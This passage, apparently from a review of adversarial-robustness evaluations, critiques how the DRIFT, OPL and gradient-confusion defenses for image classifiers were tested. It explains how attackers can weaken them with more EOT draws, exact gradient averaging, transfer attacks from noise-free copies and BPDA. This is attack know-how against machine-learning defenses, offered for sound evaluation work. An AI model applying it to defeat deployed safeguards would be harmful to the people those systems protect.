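SAP would have been ineligible, but a small change could have got around the rule. If SAP reused the same 100 random seeds for every image, its forward pass would be deterministic, and it would have non-zero gradients and no optimization loop. Its results would be easier to reproduce, but its gradients could still be misleading, because a small change to the image can alter which units SAP prunes, and an ordinary backward pass ignores those abrupt changes.

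### Five draws where twenty do more damage

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place four small filters in front of a trained ImageNet classifier and choose one at random for each pass. They train the filters so that gradients computed through different filters point in different directions, so averaging those gradients should be of little use to an attacker.

Their main adaptive attacks average five draws per step. For a ViT-B/16, a common transformer network for images, they report 56.7% accuracy at ε = 4/255. In an appendix they also vary the number of draws:

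| Bound | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the two larger bounds, going from five draws to 20 lowers accuracy by about 19 percentage points. At 4/255, accuracy still falls by almost six points between 10 and 20 draws, so even 38.6%, which is well below the figure in the main results, is only an upper limit. Guesmi and Shafique describe the effect of the last ten draws as "partial saturation" at low bounds but acknowledge that it remains significant at larger ones.

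With only four filters, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient in four backward passes, one per filter, instead of sampling. If the defense chooses filters with equal probability, five random draws miss any particular filter 24% of the time, so each step leaves out about one of the four on average. Using each filter once would be faster and more accurate. Attacking the filters one at a time, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did with mixtures of networks, would also be worth trying.

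Guesmi and Shafique tried gradients from the classifier without its filters. Adversarial examples made entirely on the unfiltered classifier left the ViT 74.7% accurate. BPDA, which used the filters in the forward pass but not the backward pass, left it 64.2% accurate. Both attacks were weaker than averaging gradients through the filters, the reverse of what happened with SAP.

The training explains much of this difference. The filters learned to resist adversarial examples made on the unfiltered classifier, so later attacks of that kind were likely to fail. Guesmi and Shafique also tested a version without the terms that push the gradients apart, but with the same adversarial training. The ViT was then 76.1% accurate under attacks from the unfiltered classifier and only 8.5% accurate under an attack through the filters. A noise-free copy is therefore a good source of attacks on SAP, which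 was never trained to resist them, but surviving such attacks is only weak evidence that DRIFT is robust.

They also checked their gradients by holding the random choices fixed while they moved the image, and the gradients closely matched the measured slope of the loss. SAP could pass this check too, because fixing the random choices hides how the image changes the probability of each draw. DRIFT doesn't have that problem, since the image doesn't affect which filter it picks. The column for 20 draws is a better reason for doubt.

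### A transfer attack that beat the direct one

Habibi and colleagues propose Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), which uses a network of units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull one another toward a common rhythm. The units start in random states, so the same image can get different outputs on different passes. OPL uses neither adversarial training nor image cleaning. It is 86.8% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

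Its evaluation includes several of the eight steps. All the results below are for ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy of OPL |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, randomized version, 20 draws | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.1% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 81.8% |
| Examples made on a ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

The attacker in the last row made the adversarial examples on a different kind of network, without using OPL's weights, and they did more damage than either white-box attack. This is the second warning sign on the list. OPL's robust accuracy is at most 70.6%, and an attacker who used the best attack for each image would probably lower it further. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer result means stronger adaptive attacks may exist, but they still report 76.6% as their headline figure.

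They are somewhat reassured that Square Attack did less damage than the gradient-based attacks, as one would expect if the gradients were useful. But this is weak evidence when the classifier is randomized, because Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the score, and noise can make an effective change look useless or a useless one look effective.

They don't report an attack from a noise-free copy of OPL. Fixing the oscillators' starting states would produce such a copy with exactly the same weights, so it would match OPL more closely than a ResNet-50 does. An attacker could use it for a transfer attack or for the backward pass of BPDA. Since examples from an unrelated network already work better than the direct attacks, this seems the most important missing test.

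However, randomness may not be the main obstacle. PGD with five draws did about as well as AutoAttack with 20, although the attacks differ in other ways. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version without randomness, using slightly different settings, and measured 76.8% robust accuracy. If its gradients are also misleading, the repeated oscillator updates could be the cause. Running the standard version of AutoAttack on that network would be an easy way to learn more, since it adds Square Attack and two other attacks, and no noise would interfere with them.

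### Bias that averaging leaves in place

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a defense with no randomness. It alters the probabilities that a classifier returns, without ever changing the predicted label, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a misleading direction. The paper argues that expectation over transformation (EOT) should not help the attacker, because averaging reduces variance but can't remove a deterministic bias.

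The argument is correct and applies to SAP's gradients too. But SAP also shows that an attacker may be able to replace a biased gradient instead of averaging it. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives a simple example. One version of an earlier defense reversed the slope of the loss that attackers measured, and attackers beat it by moving in the opposite direction.

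The bias in gradient confusion is also only partial. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction the defense revealed was on average about 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. An attacker who is 28 degrees off course still makes 88% as much progress with each small step as one who follows the true direction. On ImageNet, many of the angles were near 50 degrees, which reduces the progress to 64%. Errors of this size would slow an attack that follows gradients but wouldn't reverse its progress.

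In the main experiments, attackers had at most 1,000 queries per image. Under that limit, the defense cut the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7% under a per-pixel bound. The two adaptive tests are less informative. One used EOT, repeating each query ten times. The defense returns the same answer every time, so nine out of ten queries were wasted. This attack succeeded on 24.0% of ImageNet images. The other repeatedly reversed its direction when it stopped making progress, and succeeded on 30.1%. Ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% of images for the same network under a per-pixel bound, so if the adaptive tests used that bound too, they were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve.

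The paper's main experiments don't include an attack that uses the undefended classifier's gradients, because the threat model doesn't give the attacker the weights. The defense never changes a label, so every adversarial example such an attack found for the undefended classifier would also fool the defended one.

The defense is therefore useful only against attackers who have neither the weights nor a good substitute network and who depend on the returned probabilities. An attacker who uses only the predicted labels gets the same answers as without the defense. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own defense, which multiplies a classifier's raw scores by a random factor and also preserves the label. They note that attacks using only labels usually need thousands of queries, while the best attacks on probabilities may need dozens. That difference may be useful to a company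 that can limit queries.
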